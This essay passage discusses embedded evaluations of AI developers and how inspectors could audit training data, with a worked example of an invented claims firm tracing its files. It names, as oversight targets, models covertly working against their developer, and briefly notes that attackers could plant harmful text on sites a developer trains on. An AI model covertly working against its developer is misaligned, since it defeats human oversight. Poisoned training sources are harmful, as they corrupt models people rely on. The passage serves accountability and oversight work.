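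OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which assessors may receive "training and evaluation data", depending on what each assessment needs. Each organisation has a different task:

| Assessor | Task | Access to training data |
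|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | "Relevant training data", selected checkpoints and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and transcripts from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
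| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and finding faults in them | Model internals; the announced terms don't mention data sources |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Apollo may well see training data while checking whether it encourages models to deceive people, but none of the announced tasks is to find out who supplied the data or whether the supplier had permission.

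The terms would also make a chance discovery difficult to report. Under the conditions Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a dataset was full of insurance claims, Apollo couldn't publish that without a document or OpenAI's confirmation.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from other safety researchers. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Publishing this would be useful in any inspection, because readers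 could tell whether inspectors looked and found nothing or were refused access.

An outside whistleblower can't send embedded evaluators to look for a particular file. But the evaluators could easily answer some general questions, such as whether the developer keeps a manifest for every training run and whether it links each manifest to the released parameters. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see, so those standards could still include training-data records.

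### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons not to open their training data to everyone. The data may contain personal information, and an inspector who reads claim forms exposes the claimants a second time. The choice of data is also a trade secret, and often an expensive one. Anthropic considers training information commercially sensitive, and says some of what it withholds could help malicious actors. For example, someone who knew which websites a developer relies on could plant harmful text there.

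These are mostly reasons against publication, and an inspection can often avoid the harm:

- **Privacy.** The inspector runs the search on the developer's own computers and takes away only the answer, such as "312 matches in 4 files". The claims firm can supply fingerprints of its forms instead of the forms themselves, though anyone who can guess a form's contents can also test the guess against its fingerprint.
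- **Trade secrets.** The two sides agree on the list of searches beforehand, so the inspector can't explore the rest of the data. If the developer arranged its hashes in a tree, it can prove that one file belongs to the committed dataset without revealing the others.
- **Security.** Choi and colleagues suggest re-running training on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would otherwise share only hashes.

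Someone with authority over the developer should also see the unredacted result. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the board that oversees OpenAI, even if the public version omits some of them. For a complaint about personal data, a privacy authority would be a better recipient because it is independent of the company. OpenAI's arrangement for the New York Times' lawyers shows that a supervised search is possible, although a developer should use a copy of the index so that a mistake can't destroy the original.

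These arrangements protect developers from inspectors better than they protect the public from a dishonest developer. If an inspector can run only an agreed list of searches on a machine the developer controls, they have to trust that the index is complete. The test with 100 known documents helps, but it shows only that the search works on indexed files. The inspector can check for missing files by comparing the index's total token count with the training log, but a gap of a few million tokens in several trillion might be either a rounding error or the clerk's forms missing from the index.

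### What the claims firm could ask for

The claims firm in the invented case has a much easier task than a stranger who has only a finished model. Its contract lets it inspect the supplier's records once a year, and it knows exactly what it sent. The inspector can start with 250 delivery files and trace them forward instead of searching trillions of tokens.

The firm could ask the supplier for:

1. the intake record for each of the 250 files;
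2. every file that the supplier's software made from them, including copies it sent to subcontractors;
3. a list of the jobs that read any of those files, with the purpose and date of each;
4. the manifest and checkpoint hashes for any of those jobs that trained a model;
5. a search of the prepared training text for 200 claimants' names, chosen by the firm and kept secret until the day.

If a fine-tuning job read the file for batch 0914 and its log shows a complete pass through the data, the supplier trained on form 845210. The prepared text would show whether the claimant's name was still in it, and so whether the supplier broke the contract. If only the search tool for the firm's staff read the files, the clerk's suspicion is probably wrong. The supplier's job records don't cover the subcontractors' computers, so the firm should then ask the subcontractors the same questions about any copies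 they received.
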